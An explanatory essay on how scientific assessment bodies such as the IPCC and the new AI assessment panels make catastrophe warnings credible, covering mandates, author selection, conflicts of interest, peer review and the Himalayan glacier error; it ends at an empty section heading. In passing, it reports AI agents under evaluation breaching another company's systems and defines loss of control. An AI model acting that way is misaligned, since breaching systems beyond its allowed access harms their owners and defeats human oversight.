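# How scientific assessment bodies establish the credibility of catastrophe warnings

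## What a scientific assessment is and why warnings need one

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the existing research on a question for decision-makers, rather than doing new research. Governments commission one when a decision depends on science that ministers and officials cannot evaluate themselves, such as whether industrial chemicals are thinning the ozone layer, how much carbon dioxide will warm the planet or, since 2023, whether people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. The procedure behind an assessment matters especially when the question concerns a catastrophe that has not happened. Readers who cannot check the science can still find out who chose the experts, who criticised their drafts and what happened to the objections.

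The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) gives a fuller definition. For this report, a committee of the National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, compared eight assessment processes. The committee called assessments "collective, deliberative processes" in which experts weigh and synthesize existing science to answer users' questions. It chose the word "processes" because some assessments never produce a report, and because it thought the exchange between scientists and officials could matter as much as the document. It also warned against judging an assessment only by the standards of science or only by those of democratic politics, since an assessment connects the two and differs from both.

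### Climate, ozone, nuclear winter and AI

The best-known assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988 and which published its first report in 1990. It now has 195 member governments. Scientists write the reports, and the governments approve a short summary of each report line by line.

Several national and international ozone assessments preceded the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals. After the treaty, standing expert panels began reporting periodically on the atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of substitutes.

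Nuclear winter has never had a standing body to assess it. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in a research paper that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and chill the continents. The National Research Council published an assessment of the idea in 1985, and the National Academies returned to the subject in 2025.

Two scientific assessment bodies cover AI, and both are new. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

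The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts to it in February 2026. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its first thematic brief followed in September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief is about loss of control, which the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

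### Judging a warning without being able to test it

Suppose a minister hears from one scientist that a technology could kill millions of people and from another that the danger is fanciful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects to her trying to settle the scientific question herself, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over her, which is why she needed them in the first place. Her remaining option is to judge the experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to do this: how the rivals argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

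Goldman thought the track record might be the best of the five, and his example shows why. Almost nobody today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly answers such questions correctly in advance must know something that others don't, and a layperson can establish this without learning any astronomy.

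Warnings of catastrophe are hard to judge by whether they come true. The outcome that would prove the expert right is the one everybody wants to prevent, and if governments heed the warning and act, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN AI Panel described the same difficulty for policymakers when it released its preliminary report. The panel said that they need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

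A field can recover some of the loss by getting smaller or earlier predictions right. Climate science has done this. In 2007 the National Academies committee judged that projections from the 1970s still held in many ways. But nobody has observed a nuclear winter, and the systems that most worry AI researchers do not yet exist.

The other kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. A minister watching a debate can notice that only one side answers every objection, but a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Counting how many people agree has a subtler flaw. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the people agreeing would have disagreed if the claim were false.

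Interests are easier to look up, and they matter. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to see. Goldman mentions research communities that overstate the strength of their evidence to attract funds. Sceptics could make the same charge against any field that studies disasters.

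In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that citizens who cannot assess the science directly can still assess whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. But finding out what most of a literature concludes, and whether its authors are reliable, takes training that few citizens have and time that few ministers have. A scientific assessment does this work once, in public, for all of them.

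### Papers, open letters and forecasts

Warnings that reach the public in other forms each lack something an assessment is meant to supply. A research paper reports what its own authors observed or calculated. Journal reviewers check that work, but they do not have to weigh it against everything else known on the question. The 1983 nuclear winter paper, for example, presented a new result whose assumptions other scientists had yet to examine.

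In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence open letter stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures were good evidence that the worry was widespread among people who knew the field, but they didn't show which signatories had examined the case independently and which had trusted a colleague. Goldman's layperson needs to know this before counting the signatories.

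A single expert's forecast is one person's judgement, even if it rests on a lifetime of knowledge. In December 2024, for example, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. An expert making such a forecast chooses which evidence to consider, and no one can require the expert to answer objections.

In an assessment, a group with a mandate reviews all the relevant research and submits its drafts to critics. The National Research Council committee pointed out that assessments take scientists away from research and can deter good people from serving when too many run at once. Assessments are also slow. They can be no better than the existing research, and even a large group of careful experts cannot make up for a lack of studies.

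### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Scholars of environmental policy have studied why governments act on some assessments and ignore others. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) proposed that users must see the information as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information appears to meet scientific standards. Salient, or relevant, information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. Legitimate information comes from a process that seems fair and takes account of the interests and circumstances of the people it affects.

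All three are judgements, and different people make them differently. The National Academies committee held that scientific experts decide whether an assessment is credible, while everyone with a stake in the matter decides whether it is legitimate, much as they would judge a court or an election. Cash and colleagues allow any user to judge credibility but add that users often cannot do so independently and rely on proxies: whether science or "interests" seemed to determine the result, which respected people took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. On either account, a minister trusts the science without evaluating it directly.

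Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must meet a minimum standard on every quality, so strength in one cannot make up for a lack of another. Their example of an irrelevant assessment is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. It was intended for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in the questions its scientists asked and largely ignored it.

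A measure that strengthens one quality of an assessment can weaken another. In its early years, the IPCC prioritized credibility through peer review and strict vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to question its legitimacy, asking why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

Closely involving the people who will use a report helps keep it relevant to their questions, but can also make it less credible. This happened in the US Climate Change Science Program, a federal programme whose assessments needed the approval of senior officials. The National Research Council committee observed that the close involvement of users led some scientists to suspect that those users might control the conclusions.

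Making an assessment more legitimate can also make it less relevant. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of the scenarios that the IPCC used to explore possible futures. The IPCC produced many complicated storylines to give conflicting viewpoints a fair hearing. According to the study, fewer and simpler scenarios would have been more useful and more credible, but they would have excluded less typical views.

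AI makes it harder for an assessment to be both thorough and timely. IPCC assessment cycles last six or seven years, which allows extensive review, but an AI report that took that long would describe obsolete systems. The UN AI Panel therefore reports every year and can issue thematic briefs in between. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that these briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Relying on peer-reviewed research is also a problem. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that important AI research often appears outside peer-reviewed journals and that companies keep much of the most current data to themselves.

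Although the three qualities can compete, one change can sometimes improve them all. For example, including scientists from developing countries in an assessment dominated by northern institutions can add missing knowledge, raise better questions and make the process fairer. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed the Cash group's working paper, concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they improve all three qualities together.

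The evidence for this framework is suggestive rather than strong. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that the 2003 article drew on more than thirty case studies, but the original cases in the working paper concern matters such as groundwater in the Great Plains and El Niño forecasts, where users could soon see whether the advice was good. Sarkki and colleagues relied on eight interviews and two workshops of eleven people each. The National Academies committee conceded that it is virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect on a decision from the effects of economics and politics. It adopted the three qualities because they are easier to observe and plausibly linked to influence, though an influential assessment can still be wrong.

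### Procedural markers

A minister cannot observe credibility directly, but she can observe some of the steps that are supposed to produce it. A procedural marker is a feature of how a warning came about that an outsider can check, such as published review comments or recorded dissent. The US climate programme supplied a good one. To answer the suspicion of political interference, it posted each report as it stood before and after government review, so that anybody could compare the two versions and see what had changed. (Some scientists remained sceptical.)

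Six groups of markers matter most for catastrophe warnings, in roughly the order in which an assessment produces them:

1. Mandate and authorship: who asked for the assessment, what question they set, who picked the authors and what interests those authors have. Oweke notes, for instance, that four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies.
2. Review: who commented on the drafts, and whether the authors had to respond. The IPCC appoints review editors, who see that the authors of a chapter consider every comment.
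3. Stated certainty: whether words such as "likely" have a meaning fixed in advance.
4. Dissent: whether disagreement by a participant or reviewer appears in print. Ireland's representative published a short dissent over the interim AI safety report, finding its general tone "excessively negative".
5. Government approval: formal agreement by governments to the wording, as distinct from paying for the work or nominating experts. The UN's committee on atomic radiation manages without it; governments supply data and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports.
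6. Correction of errors: whether readers can report a mistake and the body has a set way of dealing with it. The IPCC adopted an error protocol in 2011 and publishes an email address for the purpose.

A marker shows how people tested a claim. An outsider should give it more weight the more likely the test was to catch a false claim, which is Goldman's point about the guru again. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would approve 95 of 100 sound claims and 30 of 100 unsound ones. Their approval would then multiply the odds that a claim is sound by a little over three. If they shared the authors' assumptions so completely that they would also approve 95 of 100 unsound claims, their approval would be no evidence that a claim is sound, although the published record of the review might look the same.

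No marker of credibility can establish that a warning is true, and some can make the text less faithful to the evidence. Government approval gives an assessment political standing, yet Pouget and colleagues report accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of compromise. A warning without such markers may still be true. The first people to raise an alarm usually have none, since nobody commissions an assessment before someone has described the danger. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess suggested in 1957 that burning fossil fuels would significantly raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, 31 years before the IPCC existed.

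## Commissioning the assessment and choosing its authors

Once someone raises an alarm, a government or scientific body must decide whether to commission an assessment. The commissioner sets the question, arranges the funding and chooses either the authors or the people who will choose them. Assessments of climate change, ozone loss, nuclear winter and AI have started in five ways, which give governments very different degrees of control.

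### Who commissions, and who can stop publication

Governments have the most control over the IPCC. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), member governments decide whether to produce a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget before writing begins. They also approve the summary at the end. A few governments can therefore delay a report without disputing any of its findings.

By October 2026 governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the three main volumes of the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear, although authors were already drafting them. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa, traces the dispute to a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028. Many governments want all three volumes published in time for the review. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the volumes on climate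 impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December the governments agreed a budget for 2027, just before the money ran out, but put off the timetable until March.

This is a burden for the IPCC, but it makes governments feel that the report is theirs. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* attributes this sense of ownership to the whole process, not only the approval at the end. Governments find it harder to disown a report's findings when they have agreed to the questions it addresses.

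The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, requires its member countries to convene expert panels and review the evidence at least every four years. The countries set the panels' terms of reference but do not approve the text, so they receive even unwelcome findings as the scientists wrote them. The panels can count on an audience and on a next report, but their work follows the treaty's needs, and a danger outside the treaty may have no panel to assess it.

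A national academy is more independent of the government that pays it. When a federal agency or Congress asks the US National Academies for a study, the two sides agree on a written statement of task. The Academies then appoint the committee, arrange the review of its draft and decide whether to publish. The sponsor cannot edit or suppress the findings, though it helped to choose the question. Readers abroad may also be unsure how far to trust a committee that another country's academy picked.

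Scientists can organise an assessment without a government sponsor. In the 1980s a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of academies and bodies representing individual disciplines, organised a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war. About 300 scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part. Governments could not veto the study's question or conclusions, but they had not promised to read the conclusions.

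A single state can also appoint a chair, as Britain did for the International AI Safety Report. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads a team of independent experts with discretion over the content. This arrangement is quick, and the interim report took six months. The writers also do not have to satisfy thirty governments. But the work depends on one government continuing to fund it, and its credibility depends heavily on one person's reputation.

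### How the IPCC selects its authors

The IPCC has the most elaborate selection procedure of these bodies. At the start of each assessment cycle, governments elect the Bureau, the scientists who lead the assessment and later choose its authors. *A New Assessment Cycle* (Hughes 2024) uses leaked diplomatic cables to show how hard a government may work for these posts. Before the 2008 election, the United States lobbied for its candidate, Chris Field, to co-chair the working group on climate impacts, and against an Iranian scientist becoming the other co-chair. American diplomats enlisted the IPCC's chair and approached six other delegations. Field was elected alongside an Argentine. The reason given in the cables was American policy towards Iran, and they contain no criticism of the Iranian's science.

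The new Bureau calls a scoping meeting, where invited experts spend up to a week drafting an outline. For the fifth assessment, 186 people attended, most of whom had worked with the IPCC before. They started from a draft by the Bureau and its staff and produced chapter titles and a list of topics for each chapter. Governments commented, the Bureau revised the outline, and governments then approved it line by line. Hughes found that governments sometimes make only small changes and sometimes rewrite a good deal of the outline. The process takes about fourteen months from the Bureau's election to the outline's approval.

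The IPCC looks for authors only after the outline is final. It used to choose them earlier, until the managers of the third assessment discovered that they had nobody qualified to write some of the sections.

The IPCC asks governments and observer organisations, such as accredited universities and environmental groups, to nominate experts. In each country an official known as the focal point, often in the environment ministry or the weather service, collects the names. Rich countries tend to have staff and routines for this, which many poorer countries lack. Hughes's *The Order of Scientific Assessment* cites an IPCC survey in which half of the developing and transition countries that replied had nominated nobody for the fourth assessment, while more than 90% of developed countries had nominated someone. Only 38 of 194 members replied, and they were probably the more engaged members, so the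 true gap may have been wider.

The Bureau members responsible for each volume select its authors. They can add people whom nobody nominated but whose publications they know. Their staff compare candidates by measures such as citation counts and the h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The approved outline largely determines the mix of disciplines, since every topic needs someone who can write about it. The procedures also require the Bureau to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

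The IPCC's announcement of the new author teams (2025) gives figures for comparing the seventh assessment, now under way, with the sixth, which finished in 2023. These figures include review editors as well as authors.

| | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Experts selected | 721 | 664 |
| Share of nominees selected | 25% | 18% |
| From developing and transition countries | 44% | 51% |
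| Women | 33% | 46% |

The global south's share of authors depends on whether they are counted by citizenship or by where they work. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counts by where they work and puts the share at 42%, which is still a record. Working Group I's volume of the first assessment, in 1990, had 35 authors, only three of them from developing countries.

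Choosing authors for regional balance conflicts with choosing them by citation scores. Hughes notes that elite universities and English-language journals dominate the usual measures of scientific standing, so a Bureau that ranked nominees by those measures alone would mostly pick people from a few rich countries. Some of the scientists Hughes interviewed complained that only half of an author team really contributes, and hinted that authors from poorer countries do less. Hughes treats the complaint as a misperception that reflects old inequalities. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, made a practical case for regional balance, arguing that many countries would not trust an assessment in which their own scientists had played no part.

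Having two routes for nominations proved useful in 2025, when the US government declined to nominate anyone. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* describes how a group of universities nominated American scientists instead. Tandon counted 55 experts at American institutions, down from 74 in the previous cycle, although a participant told Inside Climate News, in *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, that the number of US scientists was as high as before. Even by Tandon's count, the government's boycott kept out far fewer of its scientists than it might have.

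The IPCC pays none of these people for their work. They volunteer for several years, so in practice they need an employer willing to spare them, such as a university, a government laboratory or a company.

### Conflicts of interest and the Pachauri case

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, and the lack of one hurt its chair. Rajendra Pachauri, who had led the IPCC since 2002, also headed The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a non-profit in India. In December 2009 the *Sunday Telegraph* alleged that he was "making a fortune" from links with carbon-trading companies.

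TERI asked the accountants KPMG to examine Pachauri's finances. Harvey (2010) reported in *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments* that companies including Toyota and Credit Suisse had indeed paid for his advice, but that the money had gone to TERI. According to the KPMG figures in Monbiot's (2010) *The Smearing of an Innocent man*, Pachauri drew a salary of £45,000 a year from TERI and nothing from the IPCC, and earned less than £2,200 from everything else between April 2008 and December 2009. KPMG found no evidence that he had benefited personally from his advisory roles. The newspaper removed the article and apologised in August 2010. It also paid his lawyers about £53,000, according to National Geographic's *Pachauri Reflects on Cancun, Upcoming IPCC Reports on Renewable Energy, Extreme Weather*.

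TERI, the subject's own employer, had commissioned the inquiry, which would ordinarily be a reason for caution. But KPMG saw his tax returns as well as TERI's accounts, and the newspaper accepted the result. The charge of personal enrichment was false. KPMG did not examine whether the head of an institute that took money from companies with a stake in climate policy should also chair the IPCC. Pielke (2010), in *NAS on COI*, had already pointed to the US National Academies' rules, which count the interests of an expert's employer, and of any organisation the expert directs, as well as the expert's own.

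The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 on the advice of the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that had reviewed the IPCC's procedures the year before. The IPCC added the disclosure form and the rules for handling cases that November. The group that drafted the policy considered the rules other international organisations apply to salaried staff but, according to an IPCC paper on the proposal, rejected them as unsuitable for volunteers and likely to discourage people from taking part.

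The IPCC's current conflict-of-interest policy (2024) applies to the chair and the rest of the Bureau, lead authors, review editors, and the professional staff who support them, but not to contributing authors, who supply material for parts of a chapter. Everyone it covers must declare significant and relevant interests before starting work and report changes every year. The form covers jobs and consulting, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony, seats on the boards of companies or campaign groups, and who pays for the person's IPCC travel.

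The Bureau members in charge of a volume judge its authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. A separate committee judges the Bureau members' declarations and hears difficult cases and appeals. It consists of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent UN agencies, so the leadership largely judges itself, although members must step aside when their own case comes up. A person with a conflict can, for example, sell the shares or withdraw from the relevant discussions. If neither would resolve the conflict, an author can stay only in exceptional circumstances, when the committee thinks the contribution is unique and the risk manageable.

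The public sees very little of this process. If the committee lets an author stay despite an unresolved conflict, it must disclose the conflict and its reasons. Everything else is confidential, and the IPCC destroys the forms five years after the cycle ends. According to Tandon's analysis, the seventh assessment's authors include an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from a Saudi petroleum research centre. The IPCC welcomes experts from industry and says that it has reviewed every appointee for conflicts. Readers can look up the authors' employers but cannot see what any author declared or why the Bureau was satisfied.

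### Authors who assess their own work

A scientist who has spent ten years on a result may find it hard to judge a paper that contradicts it, even with no money at stake. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does little about this. It first defines a conflict broadly, as any interest that could significantly impair objectivity, but then distinguishes conflict from "bias" and limits conflicts to cases where a person could make a direct and material gain. Sincere belief in one's own findings is therefore not a conflict. The policy's remedy for bias is to put people with different views on the same team.

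Assessment authors will inevitably review some of their own work, because the people who know a subject best have usually written much of its literature. The US National Academies accept this but bar an expert from any committee whose central purpose is to review that expert's own work.

The IPCC's best-known difficulty with authors assessing their own work came with its 2001 assessment. Michael Mann was a lead author of the chapter that presented his own reconstruction of the past thousand years of temperatures, the "hockey stick" graph, which also featured prominently in the summary. Critics attacked both the statistics and Mann's role as lead author. A National Research Council committee re-examined the question in 2006 and found it plausible that the late twentieth century had been warmer than any comparable period in a thousand years, though it had much less confidence in the estimates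 for the centuries before 1600. The main finding held up reasonably well, but the IPCC's choice of author had given its opponents an argument that required no technical knowledge.

An outsider can look for the same problem by comparing a chapter's authors with its references. It is a bad sign if a headline number rests on one paper, one of that paper's authors helped write the chapter, and the chapter barely mentions published criticism of the paper. The check works less well in a small field, where almost everyone competent to judge a result helped produce it.

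### Questions outside the scope

A committee can answer its question correctly and still leave out what readers most need to know. The National Research Council's 1985 report on nuclear winter, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*, dealt with the subject in its title. The scientific unions' study, from about the same time, also examined the effects on farming and concluded that more people could die of hunger than from the explosions. The omission didn't make the Council's physics wrong, but someone who read only its report would have missed what may be the greatest danger.

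A committee may narrow an assessment's scope because it has limited time, or because a question lies beyond its members' expertise or has too little research behind it. A narrow scope can also be a way of avoiding trouble. Governments commenting on draft IPCC outlines have flagged wording they consider politically sensitive, particularly on subjects under negotiation in the UN climate talks, and a topic dropped at that stage may never reach an author. Peer reviewers mostly comment on the text they are given, so they are poorly placed to notice the omission.

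The best evidence of what a commissioner left out is a comparison between the outline the experts proposed and the one the commissioner approved. Where no earlier draft is public, a reader can compare the terms of reference with the original warning to see which parts are missing. An omission is less of a concern if the commissioner has given a reason for it or another body covers the gap. Sometimes the exclusion is explicit, as when the General Assembly confined the UN AI Panel to the non-military domain. Governments worried about AI in weapons will need to get their assessments from another body.

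## Reviewing the drafts

Even a well-chosen team of authors makes mistakes, so the IPCC has outsiders review its drafts in three rounds before publication. When the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments on the first two drafts and the authors' replies, so anyone can see who objected to a claim and what the authors did about it.

### Three rounds of comments

Only experts comment on the first draft. The authors revise it and send a second draft to both experts and governments, together with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. In the last round, governments comment in writing on the revised summary, before they meet to approve it. The IPCC's procedures set a minimum length for each round, which the governments can waive. A fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) gives the number of comments on the sixth assessment's volume on physical science:

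| Round | Who comments | Minimum time | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Experts | 6 weeks, normally 8 | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with first draft of the summary | Experts and governments | 8 weeks | 51,387 |
| Final draft of the summary | Governments | 8 weeks | 3,158 |
| Total | | | 78,007 |

Expert reviewers largely select themselves. The IPCC invites every interested expert to take part, and in the fifth assessment people registered by declaring their own expertise and agreeing not to quote or share the drafts. Self-registration lets in critics the authors would not have thought to ask, but it also makes the title "IPCC expert reviewer" weak evidence of expertise. Governments review the drafts more formally, each sending one combined set of comments through its focal point.

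According to an IPCC infographic, the reviewers of the physical science volume included 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the IPCC's member governments. The volume received about 330 comments for each of its 234 authors, and the whole sixth assessment received 206,478 comments. *Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC's procedures, had already warned that 90,000 comments on the fourth assessment were stretching the authors' ability to respond thoughtfully.

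### Review editors and published replies

Each chapter has two to four review editors to make sure the authors consider every substantive comment. Normally one is a member of the Bureau and another is an independent expert. A review editor cannot be an author or reviewer of the same material. Review editors attend the meetings where authors go through the comments, advise them on contentious points and report in writing to the governments. The lead authors have the final say on the text.

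Review editors' reports can be quite general. Andrew Watkinson, a review editor for the first chapter of the IPCC's 2007 climate impacts volume, wrote that the authors had "responded positively" to comments on the second draft, and singled out their work on making the chapter consistent with the physical science volume (IPCC, 2008).

The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. Many replies are a word or two long. In the IPCC's *SROCC First Order Draft Expert Review Comments* (2019), which covers a special report on the oceans and frozen regions, one reviewer called a chapter "sufficient and adequate" and the authors answered "Noted". Another, Jan-Christoph Otto, asked them to be clearer about how uncertain the extent of mountain permafrost is, and they answered "Accepted". A reader has to compare the draft with the published chapter to find out what they did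 in response.

The IPCC publishes far more about its reviews than the InterAcademy Council did about the review of its report on the IPCC. The Council named the twelve expert reviewers but kept their comments and the draft confidential.

### Sources that no journal has reviewed

IPCC authors rely mainly on research that journal reviewers have already checked, but some subjects have little of it. The InterAcademy Council cites a count of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume, 59% in the volume on impacts and 36% in the volume on cutting emissions. Much of the rest came from governments, companies and international agencies. A strict ban on such material would have excluded much of what is known about energy use or farming.

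At the time of the fourth assessment, authors who used an unreviewed source had to judge its quality, supply a copy for reviewers and label it in the reference list as not peer reviewed. The Council searched the assessment's three volumes and found few such labels. It recommended enforcing the rules more strictly and making clearer which sources were unacceptable.

The IPCC's procedures, as amended in 2013, give priority to peer-reviewed work. They rule out blogs, social media, broadcasts and scientific results passed on privately, and treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information. Authors must check the quality of everything they cite, and reviewers can ask for copies of sources that are not publicly available. But the procedures no longer require the label that the Council wanted enforced. They also allow reports from "other organizations", so authors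 may still cite a campaign group's report if they have checked its evidence.

### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's best-known factual error appeared in the Asia chapter of its 2007 volume on impacts. The chapter described Himalayan glaciers as retreating faster than any others in the world, with a "very high" likelihood of disappearing by 2035. According to the next sentence, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

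The Himalayan glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and they covered only about 33,000 square kilometres to begin with. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) calculated in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* that ice loss would have to be 25 times faster than it was between 1960 and 1999 for the glaciers to vanish by 2035.

The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. Cogley and colleagues traced that citation to a 1999 article in *New Scientist* and from there to an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, which gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. They traced the area figures to a 1996 paper by V. M. Kotlyakov, which forecast the total area of all glaciers outside the polar regions in 2350.

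Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections (2010), found a closer match in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which had printed almost the same sentences in April 1999, with 2350 already changed to 2035. The chapter's table of glacier retreat also matched the magazine's, including an arithmetic mistake. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, but both tables gave a rate of 135 metres a year instead of 23, the result of dividing by 21 rather than 121. The WWF report gave the correct rate and did not contain the 500,000 figure. The shared mistake makes it very likely that somebody copied the passage from the magazine and that the authors added the WWF citation later.

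The reviewers had two chances to catch the error. On the first draft, one of them asked the authors to remove the table but gave no reason, and the authors dismissed the request as an "irrelevant editorial comment". Nobody criticised the 2035 date.

The second draft drew twelve comments on the section from experts and four from governments. The expert comments and the authors' replies are in a file compiled by the IPCC (2006), and Banerjee and Collins compared the replies with the published chapter. These five exchanges show how the text survived:

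| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The glaciers cannot disappear and still cover 100,000 km² | "Missed to clarify this one" | Contradiction remains |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some large western glaciers may be growing; cites papers | "Was unable to get hold of the suggested references" | Papers not cited |
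| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Give retreat rates from outside Asia to support the comparison | "Revised the section" | No rates added |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC staff | The section has only one reference | "More references added" | Two added, one of them WWF's |
| Government of Japan | Questions the probability of the melting | "Appropriate revisions and edits made" | "Likely" added |

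In response to Japan's comment, the authors changed the second draft's statement that the glaciers' area "will shrink" to 100,000 square kilometres to "will likely shrink" in the published chapter. In IPCC usage "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so they attached a probability to a miscopied number. Hanson's comment also made matters worse, because the WWF citation made an unsourced claim look sourced.

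A comment from India was more effective. The draft summary included the glacier claim, which the Indian government called "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a supporting reference or should be deleted. The authors replied that they had removed the boxes and shortened the statements on each region. The claim did not appear in any of the assessment's four summaries for policymakers, as the Mail & Guardian reported. But nobody applied India's objection to the chapter, and part of the passage also stayed in the volume's longer technical summary.

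The authors answered eight of the sixteen comments by saying they had made revisions. They had changed nothing in five of those cases and had fixed only one of two problems in a sixth. The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so. However, none of the expert reviewers had written that the 2035 date was impossible.

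The experts best placed to check the claim were working on another volume. RealClimate (2010), a website run by climate scientists, pointed out that the physical science volume had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice by a team that included leading glaciologists. One of them, Georg Kaser, later said that he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, a few months before publication and urged him to withdraw the claim. Lal denied receiving the letter, according to a *Daily Mail* report quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010). The formal review had probably closed by the time Kaser says he wrote, since comments on the second draft of the Asia chapter, the IPCC's *Chapter 10* (2006), were due by 21 July 2006.

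The claim stood for nearly three years. On 18 January 2010, Hood (2010) reported that the IPCC would investigate it. Two days later, the IPCC (2010) conceded in a statement that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The statement gave no corrected forecast, but it defended the assessment's general conclusion that glaciers would lose ice faster during the century, which did not depend on the 2035 date. The following month, Banerjee and Collins found that readers could still download the section without any warning that it was wrong.

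### The InterAcademy Council review

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's twelve-member committee took evidence from more than 400 people and reported at the end of August. The committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but nearly everyone it consulted about review wanted the review editors to be stronger.

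The committee recommended that review editors use their full authority over authors. It also wanted them to list the most important issues soon after each round of review, so that serious objections would not get lost among minor corrections. Authors would answer the listed issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments and ignore editorial ones. Governments would send written comments on the summary before the approval meeting.

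According to a press release from the IPCC (2012), governments adopted most of the Council's recommendations in October 2010 and finished putting them into effect in June 2012. At a meeting in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) adopted new guidance for review editors and raised the maximum number per chapter to four because of their workload. Governments also made their round of comments on the final summary part of the written rules. They let each working group decide whether to name expert reviewers, though the scientists leading the fifth assessment wanted the names published.

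The governments judged that the new guidance adequately addressed the Council's advice on review editors. Yet the IPCC still promises a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, even the trivial ones. This makes the record complete but takes time authors could spend on the few comments that might expose a serious mistake.

The InterAcademy Council raised the deeper problem that the review is not truly independent, because the scientists in charge of a volume choose its review editors. It made no formal recommendation on this, but suggested that the IPCC could appoint a small group of its own or hire an outside scientific body to oversee reviews. The US National Research Council has a separate committee of about 30 academy members oversee its reviews. Under the IPCC's 2013 procedures, the Bureau members responsible for a volume still choose its review editors.

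### Correcting published errors

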